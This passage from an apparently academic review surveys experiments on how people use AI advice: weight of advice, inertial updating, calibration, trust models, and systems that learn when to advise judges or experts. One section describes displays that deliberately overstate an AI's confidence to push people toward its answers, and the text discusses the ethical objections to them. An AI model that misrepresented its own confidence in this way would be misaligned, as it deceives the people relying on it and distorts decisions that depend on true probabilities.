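In the model, the radiologist also gives the AI its full stand-alone weight, whereas Agarwal and colleagues estimated that their radiologists gave it about a quarter of that. With a quarter of the weight, her error in the first row falls from 0.507 to 0.487, so the weak AI now helps her. Here too, the low weight partly offsets counting evidence twice. The real radiologists did not gain on average, perhaps because the overlap varies from patient to patient but is fixed in the model.

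### People who do not know how good the AI is

An expert who gives an AI's prediction little weight may be reasoning correctly from a low estimate of its reliability. Someone who believes the AI is right 65 per cent of the time should give it less weight than someone who knows it is right 85 per cent of the time, and both may be following Bayes' rule.

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied how people update their beliefs when they do not know the data-generating process (DGP), here the relationship between an AI's recommendations and the truth. They recruited 377 US residents online and showed each of them 160 photographs of faces. Participants gave a probability that the person was over 21, saw either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21" from an AI, and could then change their answer. About half learned nothing about the AI. The others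 read that it was right about 76 per cent of the time, and with every recommendation they saw the AI's accuracy for people over 21 (83 per cent) and under 21 (70 per cent).

Participants' accuracy rose from 61.8 per cent to 66.2 per cent after they saw the recommendations, still well below the AI's 76.3 per cent. They left their estimate unchanged 78.6 per cent of the time. In a log-odds model like the one fitted for the radiologists, participants gave a weight of 0.51 to the AI's evidence and 0.78 to their own estimate, while the radiologists gave 0.26 and 0.88. By this measure both groups show automation neglect.

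But the log-odds model describes these participants badly. By Bayes' rule, a recommendation should move people most when they are unsure and least when they are nearly certain. The participants did the opposite when the AI contradicted them. Those who had put the probability at 10 per cent or less started at 2.5 per cent on average and rose to 31.8 per cent after seeing "More likely Over 21". That recommendation is 2.75 times as common for people over 21 as for younger people, so if it were independent evidence, Bayes' rule would raise 2.5 per cent only to about 7. Participants who started between 40 and 50 per cent rose by just 8 points, although Bayes' rule would raise an estimate of 45 per cent to 69.

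A rule called weighted inertial updating fits much better. It assumes that a person reads "more likely over 21" as a claim that the probability is above some threshold. If her own estimate is already above the threshold, she keeps it, and otherwise she moves it part of the way to the threshold. In the best-fitting version, she moves it 41 per cent of the way to a threshold of 68 per cent, so an estimate of 2.5 per cent becomes 29 per cent and one of 45 per cent becomes 54 per cent. This version captured 95 per cent of the predictable variation in people's answers, compared with 42 per cent for the log-odds model, which has the same number of parameters. It also described about two thirds of the participants better.

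Kovach and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the radiologists' data. When the AI's probability was above 66 or below 33 per cent, radiologists also changed their estimates more if the AI contradicted a confident estimate than if they had been unsure. Kovach and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and a contradiction is harder to define when the AI gives a number. If the pattern is real, the weight of 0.26 averages large changes in some readings with almost none in others, so it would be a poor guide to how radiologists respond to the AI on the cases a deferral rule sends them.

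Large changes to extreme estimates can be rational, because people's extreme estimates are often wrong. Suppose that when a participant gives a 2.5 per cent chance that the person in the photograph is over 21, the person is over 21 a quarter of the time. A participant who knows this about herself should move to about 48 per cent when the AI disagrees, so moving to 32 per cent is too little.

Participants who had received no information also underestimated the AI's accuracy, putting it at 67 per cent on average after the task when it was actually 76.3 per cent. A Bayesian who believed this would give the AI's evidence about 0.61 of its proper weight, because log(0.67/0.33) is 61 per cent of log(0.763/0.237). This underestimate could therefore account for most of the gap between a weight of 1 and the estimated 0.51.

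The weight that individuals gave the AI is consistent with this. It averaged 0.34 in the inertial model, and was 0.034 higher for each extra 10 points of believed AI accuracy and 0.028 lower for each extra 10 points of confidence in one's own first estimates. However, participants reported these beliefs at the end, so some may have rated the AI poorly because they had ignored it.

Telling people the AI's accuracy made almost no difference to how they updated, and Kovach and colleagues conclude that giving an overall accuracy rate may not be enough. But the information also hardly changed people's beliefs about the AI's accuracy. The informed group estimated it at 68.2 per cent, despite having read the correct figure. The experiment is therefore little evidence of how people would behave if they believed that figure.

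Wrong beliefs about an AI can also persist when people see its results. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with a different fixed accuracy on each. As people saw how it performed, they moved their beliefs about its accuracy in the right direction, but at roughly half the Bayesian rate. They also carried beliefs from one task to the next. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher on the next. People relied on the AI mainly according to how accurate they believed it was. If radiologists behave similarly, then when a hospital adds a new finding to an existing AI, they are likely to judge its accuracy on that finding partly by its record on the old ones.

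### Knowing one's own accuracy

How much weight a person should give the AI's advice also depends on how accurate that person is. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, used the same 160 photographs to test whether people who judge their own accuracy correctly gain more from the AI. A random 493 of the 732 participants saw an AI's probability on half of the photographs, and the rest always worked alone. The researchers measured each person's calibration and ability (the share of unaided answers on the right side of 50 per cent). Most people were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points.

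The AI was more accurate than about 94 per cent of people working alone. Seeing its probability raised average accuracy by 6.9 percentage points from 65.5 per cent, but 68 per cent of those who saw it were still less accurate than they would have been had they copied it. Weaker participants gained more. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 1.4 points more. Low-ability participants who knew their ability was low gained nearly 10 points.

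Underconfidence and overconfidence seem to cause different errors. Less confident people lost more on photographs where the AI was wrong, and more confident people lost more where it was right. Underconfidence raises the harmful switching rate *a*, and overconfidence lowers the helpful switching rate *c*. A deferral rule would have to treat an underconfident person and an overconfident one differently, even if they were equally accurate alone.

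Calibration did not predict accuracy among people who never saw the AI, which it should have done if it were only a proxy for ability that the test measured badly. Correcting for measurement error made the estimated effect of calibration larger but less precise.

In Caplin and colleagues' experiment, the gap in accuracy between participants at the 75th and 25th percentiles was 5.8 points without the AI and 3.9 with it. They estimate that it would be 2.3 with the AI if everyone were perfectly calibrated. The journal version, *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, keeps this conclusion. But the estimate extrapolates from differences between people. Nobody in the experiment received calibration training, and well-calibrated people may differ from others in ways that training would not change.

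In his main analysis, Martin, who co-wrote both experiments with faces, found an association in the same direction among Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists. It appeared only when he considered accuracy and calibration together, so a hospital that measured only its radiologists' accuracy would miss it.

### Telling a bias from a mistaken belief

We cannot tell from people's estimates before and after they see advice whether they reason badly or have wrong beliefs. Kovach and colleagues show that any change between two estimates other than 0 or 100 per cent is consistent with Bayes' rule, if a person may believe anything about how the AI's recommendations relate to what she has seen. For example, a radiologist who ignores the AI may believe that it only ever repeats her own reading. The exception is someone who is completely certain, because no evidence should change her estimate. Participants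 did move a long way from near-certainty, but someone who clicks 0 on a slider may only mean "very unlikely".

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask people for the belief that Bayes' rule uses. They would ask a radiologist, for example, how often an opacity is present among patients for whom she would estimate a 30 per cent chance on her own and the AI estimates 70. If her final estimate matches her answer, she is reasoning correctly from what she believes, and any error is in the belief. Otherwise, she is combining the evidence wrongly. Kovach and colleagues asked about the AI's overall accuracy, which does not give this number.

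A second test would give randomly chosen participants feedback on many cases where they and the AI disagreed, and check that their beliefs had changed. If their beliefs became accurate but the weights stayed the same, the problem would be a bias. A third test would vary the overlap by giving some people an AI that has only the information they have and others an AI that has separate information, and explaining the difference to them. People who allow for overlap should give the first AI less weight. Researchers could use artificial cues, as in Amin and colleagues' model, so that they know the correct weight exactly.

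If radiologists underuse an AI because they underestimate its accuracy, training that shows them its record should help. But if they also count shared evidence twice, only teaching them to trust the AI more can increase their error. In the first row of the table, training that raised a radiologist's weight on the AI from a quarter to the full amount would raise her error from 0.487 to 0.507, which is worse than if she read alone. Feedback on cases where she and the AI disagreed would be safer than an overall accuracy figure, because it would show her how often the AI is right when it contradicts her.

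If the problem is a bias that feedback does not remove, the hospital could change what the radiologist sees. Software could combine her first estimate with the AI's, or show only what the AI adds to her estimate. Caplin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training improved people's calibration, sometimes in under an hour. It is an open question whether such training also makes people better at using AI advice.

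The difference also affects how long a deferral rule stays accurate. If switching rates come from beliefs about the AI, they will change as radiologists gain experience, and estimates of advised accuracy will need regular updating. Rates that come from a settled habit of combining evidence should stay stable for longer, at least until the AI or the display changes.

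## Lay judgements: predicting when people take advice

A developer can fit a deferral rule without knowing whether people misuse advice out of bias or mistaken belief, as long as she can predict how they will answer after seeing the AI's prediction. Several research groups have therefore fitted models directly to people's choices, without starting from what Bayes' rule would recommend. Nearly all of their data come from lay people doing short tasks online, so the methods should carry over to experts better than the numerical results.

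### Recovering the answer people would have given alone

Calculating *a* and *c* requires the person's answer before they see the prediction, but in many workplaces the prediction is on the screen from the start. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, estimated that answer from the same person's answers on other cases without the AI.

The researchers asked 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to sort 256 distorted photographs into 16 categories such as chair, bear and truck. On three quarters of the photographs, an AI helped by shading each category according to the probability it gave that category. Participants learned the right answer after every photograph. The researchers made three versions of the AI, one less accurate than the average person, one about as accurate and one more accurate. Each participant worked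 with one version and wasn't told how accurate it was.

The first part of the model describes answers without the AI. It is an item-response model, a kind that psychologists use to score tests:

log-odds of a right answer alone = discrimination · ability − difficulty

Each person has an ability, and each photograph has a difficulty and a discrimination (how strongly ability matters). If ability and discrimination are both 1, a person has a 62 per cent chance of being right (log-odds of 0.5) on a photograph with a difficulty of 0.5, and a 27 per cent chance on one with a difficulty of 2. In the model, people who are wrong are equally likely to pick any of the other 15 categories. Another equation links each person's chance of being right to how often they report low, medium or high confidence.

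The second part describes what happens when the AI's prediction is there. A person who agrees with the AI keeps the answer, and one who disagrees switches to the AI's answer with probability q. If p is the chance of being right alone, then

chance of being right when the AI is right = p + (1 − p) · q

chance of being right when the AI is wrong = p · (1 − q)

Suppose someone would get 62 per cent of certain photographs right alone, and gets 81 per cent of them right when the AI is right. The AI has corrected 19 of the 38 errors they would have made per hundred photographs, so q is 0.5. Tejeda and colleagues estimated q in two steps. First, they used the answers given without AI to estimate every ability and difficulty, and from these filled in the most probable unaided answer and confidence for each photograph that a person saw with the AI. Then they found the values of q that best fit the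 answers people actually gave. They let q vary between individuals and depend on the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and the version of the AI.

To check the result, they had another 75 people answer before seeing the AI's answer, so that they could see who switched. As before, participants switched most when they were unsure and the AI was confident, and they switched more with the more accurate versions of the AI. Final accuracy was also similar. For the three versions, it was 57, 62 and 68 per cent when participants saw the AI's answer from the start, and 56, 61 and 65 per cent when they answered first.

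In this model, q is the same whether the AI is right or wrong, so *a* and *c* can differ only if the AI's confidence or the person's own differs between the two situations. Suppose a person switches in 80 per cent of disagreements when the AI is confident and in 30 per cent when it isn't. If the AI is confident in 70 per cent of the cases where only the AI is right, and in 20 per cent of those where only the person is right, *c* is 0.65 and *a* is 0.40.

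The model also assumes that people shown the AI's prediction start by forming the same opinion they would have formed alone. If the display makes them look less carefully, the model counts the result as switching. This matters little for predicting accuracy, but it would mislead a designer who wanted to know why people followed the AI.

In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers report that participants relied on the AI better than 87 to 97 per cent of randomly drawn policies, depending on the version. That is a fairly low bar, since many random policies follow the AI when it is unsure and ignore it when it is confident. Still, even the weakest version made people more accurate, and the researchers report no automation bias. Participants had two advantages that radiologists lack, since they were recognising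 everyday objects and got feedback every few seconds.

### Whether people move, and how far

The same average weight of advice can come from very different behaviour. Suppose people start at 40 per cent, see advice of 80 per cent, and give it an average weight of 0.25. Everyone might move to 50 per cent, or a quarter of them might copy the advice while the rest ignore it. If the decision changes at 60 per cent, nobody changes it in the first case, but a quarter of people do in the second.

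Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, proposed a two-step model of how people respond to advice. In the activation step, a person either keeps their first answer or changes it. In the integration step, a person who is changing their answer decides how far to move it. The experiments, with over 1,100 people, used four tasks of 32 questions each. The tasks were naming the period of a painting, naming the city in a photograph, spotting sarcasm in Reddit posts, and guessing from census data whether someone earns at least $50,000. Everyone gave a first answer on a slider, saw advice and answered again. An answer counted as changed only if it moved by more than the width of the slider's knob. The advice was the average answer of about 50 earlier participants, but half of the people read that it came from an AI and half that it came from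 other people.

When the advice was labelled as coming from an AI, people changed about 6 percentage points more of their answers on paintings, cities and incomes, where they thought an AI would do better than a person, and about 6 points fewer on sarcasm, where they thought a person would do better. Among the answers that people did change, the researchers found no significant difference in the weight of advice between the two labels. An increase of one standard deviation in people's confidence in their first answer cut the odds that they changed it by about 44 per cent, while the same increase in their confidence in the advice raised the odds by about 24 per cent.

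A smaller experiment with 37 dermatologists, who judged from photographs whether to biopsy a skin lesion, gave broadly similar results. The dermatologists changed about 30 per cent of their answers after seeing advice from an AI that was right 83 per cent of the time, and their accuracy rose from 67.6 to 74 per cent. More experienced dermatologists were less likely to change an answer, but experience had no clear effect on how much they changed it. If experts behave this way, a hospital that builds trust in its AI will mostly increase the number of readers who change their answers, and only slightly increase the size of each change.

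### Showing more confidence than the AI has

If people are more likely to change their answers when advice is shown as confident, a designer can influence them by changing the confidence displayed. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this on the same four tasks. They first trained two small neural networks on 7,871 answers from 246 people, one to predict whether a person would change their answer and the other to predict how far. The inputs included the person's confidence, the advice's confidence, whether the two agreed, and details such as age and education. On data outside the training set, the first network gave an answer that people changed a higher probability of changing than one they kept in about 81 per cent of comparisons, and the second explained 73 per cent of the variation in how far people moved.

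They then looked for the display that would lead these simulated people to the best final answers. For the answer that the AI favours,

displayed log-odds = u · (AI's log-odds) + v

With u = 1 and v = 0, the display shows the AI's actual confidence. A positive v sets a minimum for the displayed confidence, which is 73 per cent when v = 1. The formula never changes which answer the AI recommends. The researchers chose u and v to minimise the average log loss of the predicted final answers, counting the first answer when the person keeps it and the revised answer when they change it. The best v was large. With made-up values of u = 1 and v = 2, actual confidences of 60, 80 and 95 per cent would appear as 92, 97 and 99 per cent.

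Overstating the AI's confidence can help because people overrate their own answers. Suppose someone copies the AI only if its confidence is at least 10 points above her own. She says she is 75 per cent sure but is right only 56 per cent of the time, while the AI is 80 per cent sure and right 80 per cent of the time. If the display shows the AI's true confidence, she keeps her own answer. If it shows 86 per cent, she switches to the AI's answer, which is more likely to be right. Someone who copied too readily would need a display that understated the AI's confidence.

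The simulation predicted a rise of 1.9 points in final accuracy. The researchers then recruited 50 new Americans for each task and showed each person either the honest or the altered display. Accuracy was higher with the altered display on nearly all tasks. British participants who saw the altered display ended 8.5 points higher on paintings and 1.7 points higher on cities. The gain in accuracy was statistically significant across the American and British data combined.

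The size of the gain is much less certain. Each comparison had about 25 people on each side, and in a further test on paintings the estimate depended on how the researchers averaged the answers. In that test, accuracy rose from 69.0 to 79.2 per cent with the honest display and from 69.9 to 82.7 per cent with the altered one, so the altered display raised it by 2.6 points more. When the researchers grouped answers by people's initial confidence and weighted each group equally, the advantage was 9.5 points.

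The same test included two displays that each showed one fixed confidence for every painting. By the grouped measure, they produced gains of 26.5 and 29.1 points, about the same as the optimised display's 28.5. The lower fixed confidence was equivalent to 75 per cent, although the AI was right on 90 per cent of the paintings. So the benefit may have come mostly from removing the low-confidence displays that people ignored, and little exaggeration may be necessary.

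The gain also depended on the task.

| Task | Answers changed (%) | Correct before advice (%) | Correct after advice (%) | AI correct in the later test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 52 | 63.7 | 75.5 | 90.1 |
| Cities | 56 | 70.7 | 77.1 | 87.5 |
| Sarcasm | 35 | 72.7 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| Incomes | 48 | 70.1 | 73.6 | 78.1 |

The first four columns come from the data for the behaviour model, when the researchers added noise that lowered the AI's accuracy to about 80 per cent. Paintings and cities, where the AI was furthest ahead of people in the later test, showed the largest gains from the altered display. The formula for advised accuracy explains why. If a bolder display raises *a* and *c* by the same amount, then

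change in accuracy = rise in both rates · (AI's accuracy − person's accuracy)

A rise of 10 points raises accuracy by 2.6 points on paintings and 0.8 on incomes, but lowers it by 1.5 points on deferred cases where the AI is right 60 per cent of the time and the expert 75. The loss would probably be larger in practice, because the change boosts the AI's least certain predictions most, so *a* would rise more than *c*. A hospital that exaggerated its AI's confidence would therefore do most harm on the cases that a good deferral rule sends to people.

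### Stakes and the last outcome

Penalties for error might also change how people use advice. Wang, Lu and Yin (2022), in *Will You Accept the AI Recommendation?*, asked 404 people to judge whether each of 40 loan applicants would default. Participants saw an AI's recommendation with a calibrated confidence, then accepted or rejected the recommendation. They earned 10 points for a right decision and lost either 5 or 20 points for a wrong one, depending on their group. They did not learn the outcomes.

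Nobody gave a first answer either. The researchers instead had 211 other people judge applicants without an AI, and trained a neural network to predict the average person's answer and confidence. In the model, a person combines that judgement with the AI's confidence into a belief w that the AI is right. Written in log-odds, the best-fitting version is

log-odds of w = m · (log-odds of the AI's confidence + log-odds from own judgement that the AI is right)

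log-odds of accepting = δ · (1 + penalty) · (2w − 1) ± κ · (own confidence − 0.5)

The penalty is measured in units of the reward, so it is 0.5 or 2. The last term is positive if the person agrees with the AI and negative if not, so the person's own judgement enters twice. The parameter m sets the combined weight of the two sources, and δ sets how consistently people choose the option they think is better.

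Wang and colleagues wrote the model with five parameters, but these reduce algebraically to m, δ and κ. They estimated a probability-distortion parameter of 1.99 at low stakes and 0.63 at high stakes, and inferred that people distort probabilities in opposite directions at low and high stakes. This inference is weakened because the parameter affects predictions only through its product with another one, so it can't be estimated separately from people's choices. The combined effect can still be compared across stakes. When the penalty was higher, people believed less in the AI and gave more weight to their own judgement.

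The penalty would not have changed a rational person's decisions. She has to choose one of two answers, and the penalty is the same for either mistake, so she should accept the AI's advice whenever w is above one half. Because people did respond to the penalty, a deferral rule that developers fit to low-stakes practice cases could overestimate how often people will accept the AI's advice in real ones.

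The model's predictions were only about as good as those of logistic regression, a standard statistical method, though they varied less between test groups. Versions that left out the person's own judgement did worse than the regression. Using one average judgement for everybody is a serious simplification, because Caplin and colleagues found that equally accurate people can respond to advice differently. *Mix and Match* criticises such models of an average person and represents the population as a mixture of types, each with its own pattern of reliance. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2024) models how each form of AI assistance changes the weight people give to the facts of a case.

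*Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023) also models how reliance changes over time. In its experiment, 245 people each made 20 income predictions with an AI that was right on 15 of them, and they learned the right answer after each prediction. The paper uses a hidden Markov model, in which a person is always in one of three unobserved states. The state, the case and the last outcome determine the chance that the person accepts the AI's recommendation. After each case the person may move to another state, with probabilities that also depend on the new case and the last outcome.

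For people whose data were not used to fit it, this model predicted individual choices better than logistic regression, two more flexible machine-learning methods, and a cost-benefit model adapted from Wang and colleagues. The comparison used macro-F1, which gives acceptances and rejections equal weight. This experiment did not display the AI's confidence, so the adapted model used the AI's past accuracy instead. The comparison therefore does not show that the hidden-state model predicts better than Wang and colleagues' best version.

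Removing the last outcome from either part of the model made its predictions worse than removing the details of the case did. Among people in the highest state who had accepted the AI's last recommendation, the chance of staying in that state was 15 percentage points higher if the recommendation had been right. People also changed states slightly less often when the penalty was high.

Li and colleagues call the states low, medium and high trust, but they ordered them by how often people accepted recommendations and did not ask anyone about trust. The "low trust" label fits one estimate badly, because people in that state were 19 percentage points more likely to stay there after accepting a right recommendation than after accepting a wrong one. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures trust more directly by asking users to rate it from 0 to 10 after each decision, once they know whether they and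 the AI were right.

If the last outcome matters, *a* and *c* depend on the order of cases as well as on the person and the display. An expert who sees the AI's predictions only on deferred cases, and gets feedback, would learn the AI's record on those cases, which is the right record for judging its predictions there. But feedback in medicine can take months, and until it arrives the expert may rely more on the AI's overall reputation.

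### An update that breaks what people learned

People can learn where an AI fails as well as how often, and an update to the AI can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a game in which an AI called Marvin labels objects on an assembly line as defective or not. The true labels were random, so players could not learn the task, but they could learn that Marvin was wrong on, say, blue squares.

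Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Players could instead pay for a perfect check, which left them with nothing for that object. Accepting was therefore worthwhile only where Marvin was right more than 80 per cent of the time. Marvin was right exactly 80 per cent of the time overall, so a player who always accepted earned nothing on average, and only those who learned where it tended to be wrong made money.

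When players were halfway through 150 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent. In one group the update only removed errors, so that Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, for example. These players scored higher than players with no update. In another group the update introduced new errors, and the players scored lower than those with no update. They had to learn again when Marvin failed, and until they did, they accepted answers they should have checked.

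Bansal and colleagues measure this risk by a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Ordinary retraining can score badly. They trained one model on 200 hospital patients and another on 5,000 to predict deaths, and logistic regression's AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77. But the new version got right only 40 per cent of the cases that the old one had got right. They propose retraining with

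loss = usual loss + weight · (usual loss on cases the old version got right)

A higher weight reduces new errors but eventually makes the model less accurate. In the tests on reoffending, hospital deaths and loan defaults, the first improvements in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly. A hospital that shows predictions could use this method to keep measured switching rates valid after an update, with little loss of accuracy.

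### Would exaggerated confidence last?

The altered display has a similar problem, because it depends on what people take "92 per cent" to mean. Vodrahalli and colleagues assumed that each person's behaviour stayed the same, and their participants answered 32 questions without ever learning whether the AI had been right. Tejeda and colleagues' participants did get feedback, and they relied more on the more accurate versions without being told which version they had. People who got feedback on the exaggerated display would probably notice that answers marked 92 per cent were right only 60 per cent of the time.

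Users might be slow to adjust, as people were in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues. A user who worked out how the display exaggerates could recover the original numbers, because the exaggeration doesn't change how the predictions rank by confidence, and the benefit would then disappear. A user who noticed only that the AI was overconfident might discount all of its predictions, including those for which 95 per cent confidence is justified. If the hospital then went back to unexaggerated numbers, users would have to relearn what they mean.

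In work with little feedback, such as reading scans, the effect could last for years. This strengthens the ethical objection, because the method works best on people who cannot find out that they were misled. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that the AI can mislead users in their experiments, and write that their methods are "not currently suitable for practical use". They present the result as a reason to model people when designing AI.

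The exaggeration also does harm when a decision depends on the probability itself. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' tasks, people only had to pick the likelier of two answers. But a doctor who recommends a risky operation only when she is at least 90 per cent sure of the diagnosis would recommend it for a patient whose true probability was 60 per cent if she believed a display of 92 per cent.

The fixed displays suggest that one constant figure may work about as well as an exaggerated one. If so, a designer could show the AI's actual accuracy on cases of that kind, such as 90 per cent for paintings. This figure would be true on average and would still avoid the low numbers that people ignore. But it would hide which predictions are doubtful, information that matters most to an expert who has knowledge that the AI lacks. The evidence comes from about 100 people looking at paintings, with an AI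 far more accurate than they were.

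## Learning when to advise: risk assessments and personal advisers

A developer who can predict when people will take advice can use those predictions to decide when to give it. *Learning to advise* means training a system to choose whether to advise a person who makes the final decision, and what to show them. Unlike in learning to defer, the system never answers a case itself.

### Showing a risk score only when it should help

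Some US judges who decide whether to release a defendant before trial see a risk score, an algorithm's estimate of how likely the defendant is to commit a crime or miss the court date. Usually, judges see a score for every defendant. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested whether people do better if they see scores for only some defendants. Data from an earlier experiment suggested they would. In that experiment, people estimated the risk, saw the algorithm's estimate and could then revise their own. In 36 per cent of cases the first estimate was closer to the outcome than the algorithm's, and in about a third of those cases the person's estimate got worse after they saw the algorithm's.

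Noti and Chen's system has two parts. The risk algorithm, which came from the earlier experiment, was trained on 47,141 defendants whom courts had released, 29.8 per cent of whom violated their release terms. The new part is an advising policy, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) that takes in the defendant's description, the algorithm's estimate and the person's own estimate. Its training data were 6,250 estimates that 250 people had made without the algorithm. They labelled a case "advise" if the algorithm's estimate was closer to the outcome than the person's, as it was in a third of cases.

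They then recruited 1,096 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who each estimated the risk for 50 defendants in steps of 10 percentage points. Everyone gave a first estimate, and anyone who then saw the algorithm's estimate could revise their own. Participants never learned what the defendants went on to do. Each person was in one of five groups.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | People | Right choice to show or withhold (%) | Quadratic score | Average weight of advice |
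|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 258 | 52.5 | 0.719 | – |
| Always | 220 | 42.0 | 0.770 | 0.32 |
| In randomly chosen cases | 200 | 58.4 | 0.755 | 0.77 |
| When the learned policy chose | 218 | 74.1 | 0.781 | 0.81 |
| Only when it was closer to the outcome | 200 | 100 | 0.825 | 0.79 |

The quadratic score is 1 minus the squared difference between the final estimate and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the defendant violated the terms and 0 otherwise. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. People with the learned policy saw the algorithm's estimate in only 37 per cent of cases, but they scored significantly higher than people who always saw it. People who saw it in randomly chosen cases did worse than people who always saw it, so the gain came from choosing the right cases.

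The last group shows how much a perfect policy could add, but no real policy could match it because the researchers used the actual outcomes to decide when to show the estimate. The estimate's appearance alone therefore gave information about what the defendant had done.

The differences between the groups are small, and someone who answered 30 per cent for every defendant, without reading the cases, would score about 0.78 or 0.79. That is as good as the people with the learned policy and nearly as good as the algorithm. Noti and Chen report that the people with the learned policy beat the algorithm on a linear score, which uses the distance between prediction and outcome without squaring it (0.622 against about 0.60). But the linear score rewards extreme answers, and someone who answered zero for everyone would get about 0.7.

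### Why the policy favours low estimates

The learned policy also changed the kind of mistake people made. If an estimate above 30 per cent counts as "high risk", people with the learned policy wrongly rated 23 per cent of the defendants who kept to their terms as high risk, compared with 38 per cent for people who always saw the algorithm's estimate and 53 per cent for people who never did. But people with the learned policy also rated 51 per cent of the defendants who went on to violate their terms as low risk, compared with 42 and 36 per cent in the other two groups. On CoDoC's objective, with λ at 0.7, the learned policy scores 57.2, always showing the estimate scores 59.3 and never showing it scores 58.8. A court most worried about missed violations would probably set a cut-off below 30 per cent, which would change these figures.

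The way Noti and Chen labelled the training data may explain the shift. The outcome is either 0 or 1, so the lower of two estimates is always closer to it if the defendant complies, and the higher one is always closer if the defendant does not. About seven in ten defendants comply, so a policy that learns the label well will show the algorithm's estimate mostly when it is lower than the person's.

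Suppose a defendant's true risk is 40 per cent, the algorithm estimates 40 and the person estimates 20. The algorithm is exactly right, but its estimate will be closer to the outcome only 40 per cent of the time, so the policy withholds it. If the person had said 60, the policy would show it. A developer could avoid this by training the policy to predict how much the algorithm's estimate would improve the quadratic score, instead of how often it is closer. In the example, the average improvement is 0.04 (0.2 squared), so the policy would show the estimate.

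The algorithm's estimates were also harsher on black defendants, though race was not one of its inputs. Noti and Chen measured how much more the errors favoured white defendants than black ones. The gap was 0.094 among people who never saw the algorithm's estimate, 0.145 with the learned policy and 0.152 among people who always saw the estimate. The gap was largest for the algorithm itself.

### Rarer advice and a stronger response

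People gave the algorithm's estimate much more weight when they saw it only sometimes. When they disagreed with it, they adopted it exactly in 30.5 per cent of cases if they always saw it, and in 68.3 per cent if they saw it only in randomly chosen cases. Within the random group, people who happened to see it less often followed it more (correlation −0.23). Noti and Chen call this the scarcity effect, but caution that other differences between the groups could explain part of the gap.

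The group shown advice at random followed the algorithm almost as readily as the group with the learned policy, even though the randomly shown advice was much less likely to improve their estimates. They may have taken the appearance of the algorithm's estimate as a sign that their own was wrong. Showing advice less often could therefore do more harm than always showing it if the policy chooses cases poorly, because people trust the advice they see.

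As in the personal finance experiment by Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, switching rates measured while an AI always gives advice may not hold once it advises selectively. Here, the measured rates would probably underestimate how often people switch when advice is selective.

People's first estimates also improved. Without the algorithm, they were at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 52.5 per cent of cases, compared with 58 per cent for people who always saw the algorithm's estimate and 62.5 per cent for those with the learned policy. This share kept rising during the experiment only with the learned policy and the perfect one. As it rose, the learned policy showed the algorithm's estimate less often, which Noti and Chen compare to training wheels.

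However, first estimates improved only slightly when measured against the actual outcomes. Part of the apparent learning could be a shift towards lower estimates, which are closer to the outcome more often.

People who always saw the algorithm's estimate learned to imitate it. The algorithm never gave a risk of zero, and these people almost stopped giving zero themselves. People who never saw the algorithm's estimate gave zero in 10.5 per cent of cases and were more accurate than usual in those cases. With the learned policy, people gave zero in 11 per cent of cases and were still more accurate than usual when they did.

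### Advisers fitted to one expert

Noti and Chen's label compares two estimates but doesn't account for whether the person will use the better one. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, include the person's response to advice in the training objective. Their system, TeamRules, advises one particular expert, who first answers each case and says how confident she is. In *The Value of AI Advice* (2024), they developed it into a framework called REV-AI, short for reliable and value-maximising AI.

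Before training an adviser, developers have to record the expert's answers and confidence on practice cases, and whether she accepts the AI's recommendation when it contradicts her. They then fit a model of the probability that she accepts. In both the 2022 version and REV-AI, this probability depends on her confidence. The 2022 version also uses the details of the case, while REV-AI uses the confidence that the AI displays. Wang and colleagues, among others, had already fitted models to predict acceptance, but here developers also use the model to train the AI.

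Suppose the system has room for one more rule. The first candidate could correct ten of the expert's errors, but she would accept its advice only 10 per cent of the time. The second could correct five, and she would accept its advice 80 per cent of the time. Training for accuracy alone would select the first, but TeamRules would select the second because it would correct four errors on average, compared with one for the first.

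The advice consists of simple rules, such as "if the patient is over 60 and has chest pain on exertion, predict heart disease". Training starts with no rules, so the expert decides everything alone. At each step the algorithm picks a case that contributes to the loss and tries adding, removing or replacing a rule. It keeps changes that lower the total loss and, early in training, some that raise it, to avoid settling too soon on a mediocre set of rules.

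The loss includes the time and effort an expert spends when the AI contradicts her, which Wolczynski and colleagues call the reconciliation cost. Write α for the cost of one disagreement, measured in wrong decisions. If α is 0.1, ten disagreements cost as much as one wrong decision. For a case where the AI contradicts the expert, the REV-AI loss is

loss = P(accept) · (loss from the AI's answer) + (1 − P(accept)) · (loss from her first answer) + α

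If the AI withholds its advice, the loss is the loss from the expert's first answer. REV-AI advises when the expected loss is lower with advice than without.

When there are two possible answers and both kinds of error cost 1, this reduces to a short rule. Let q be the probability that the AI's answer is right, so that hers is wrong with the same probability. Each time she accepts, she corrects an error with probability q and makes a new one with probability 1 − q. The AI should advise if

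P(accept) · (2q − 1) > α

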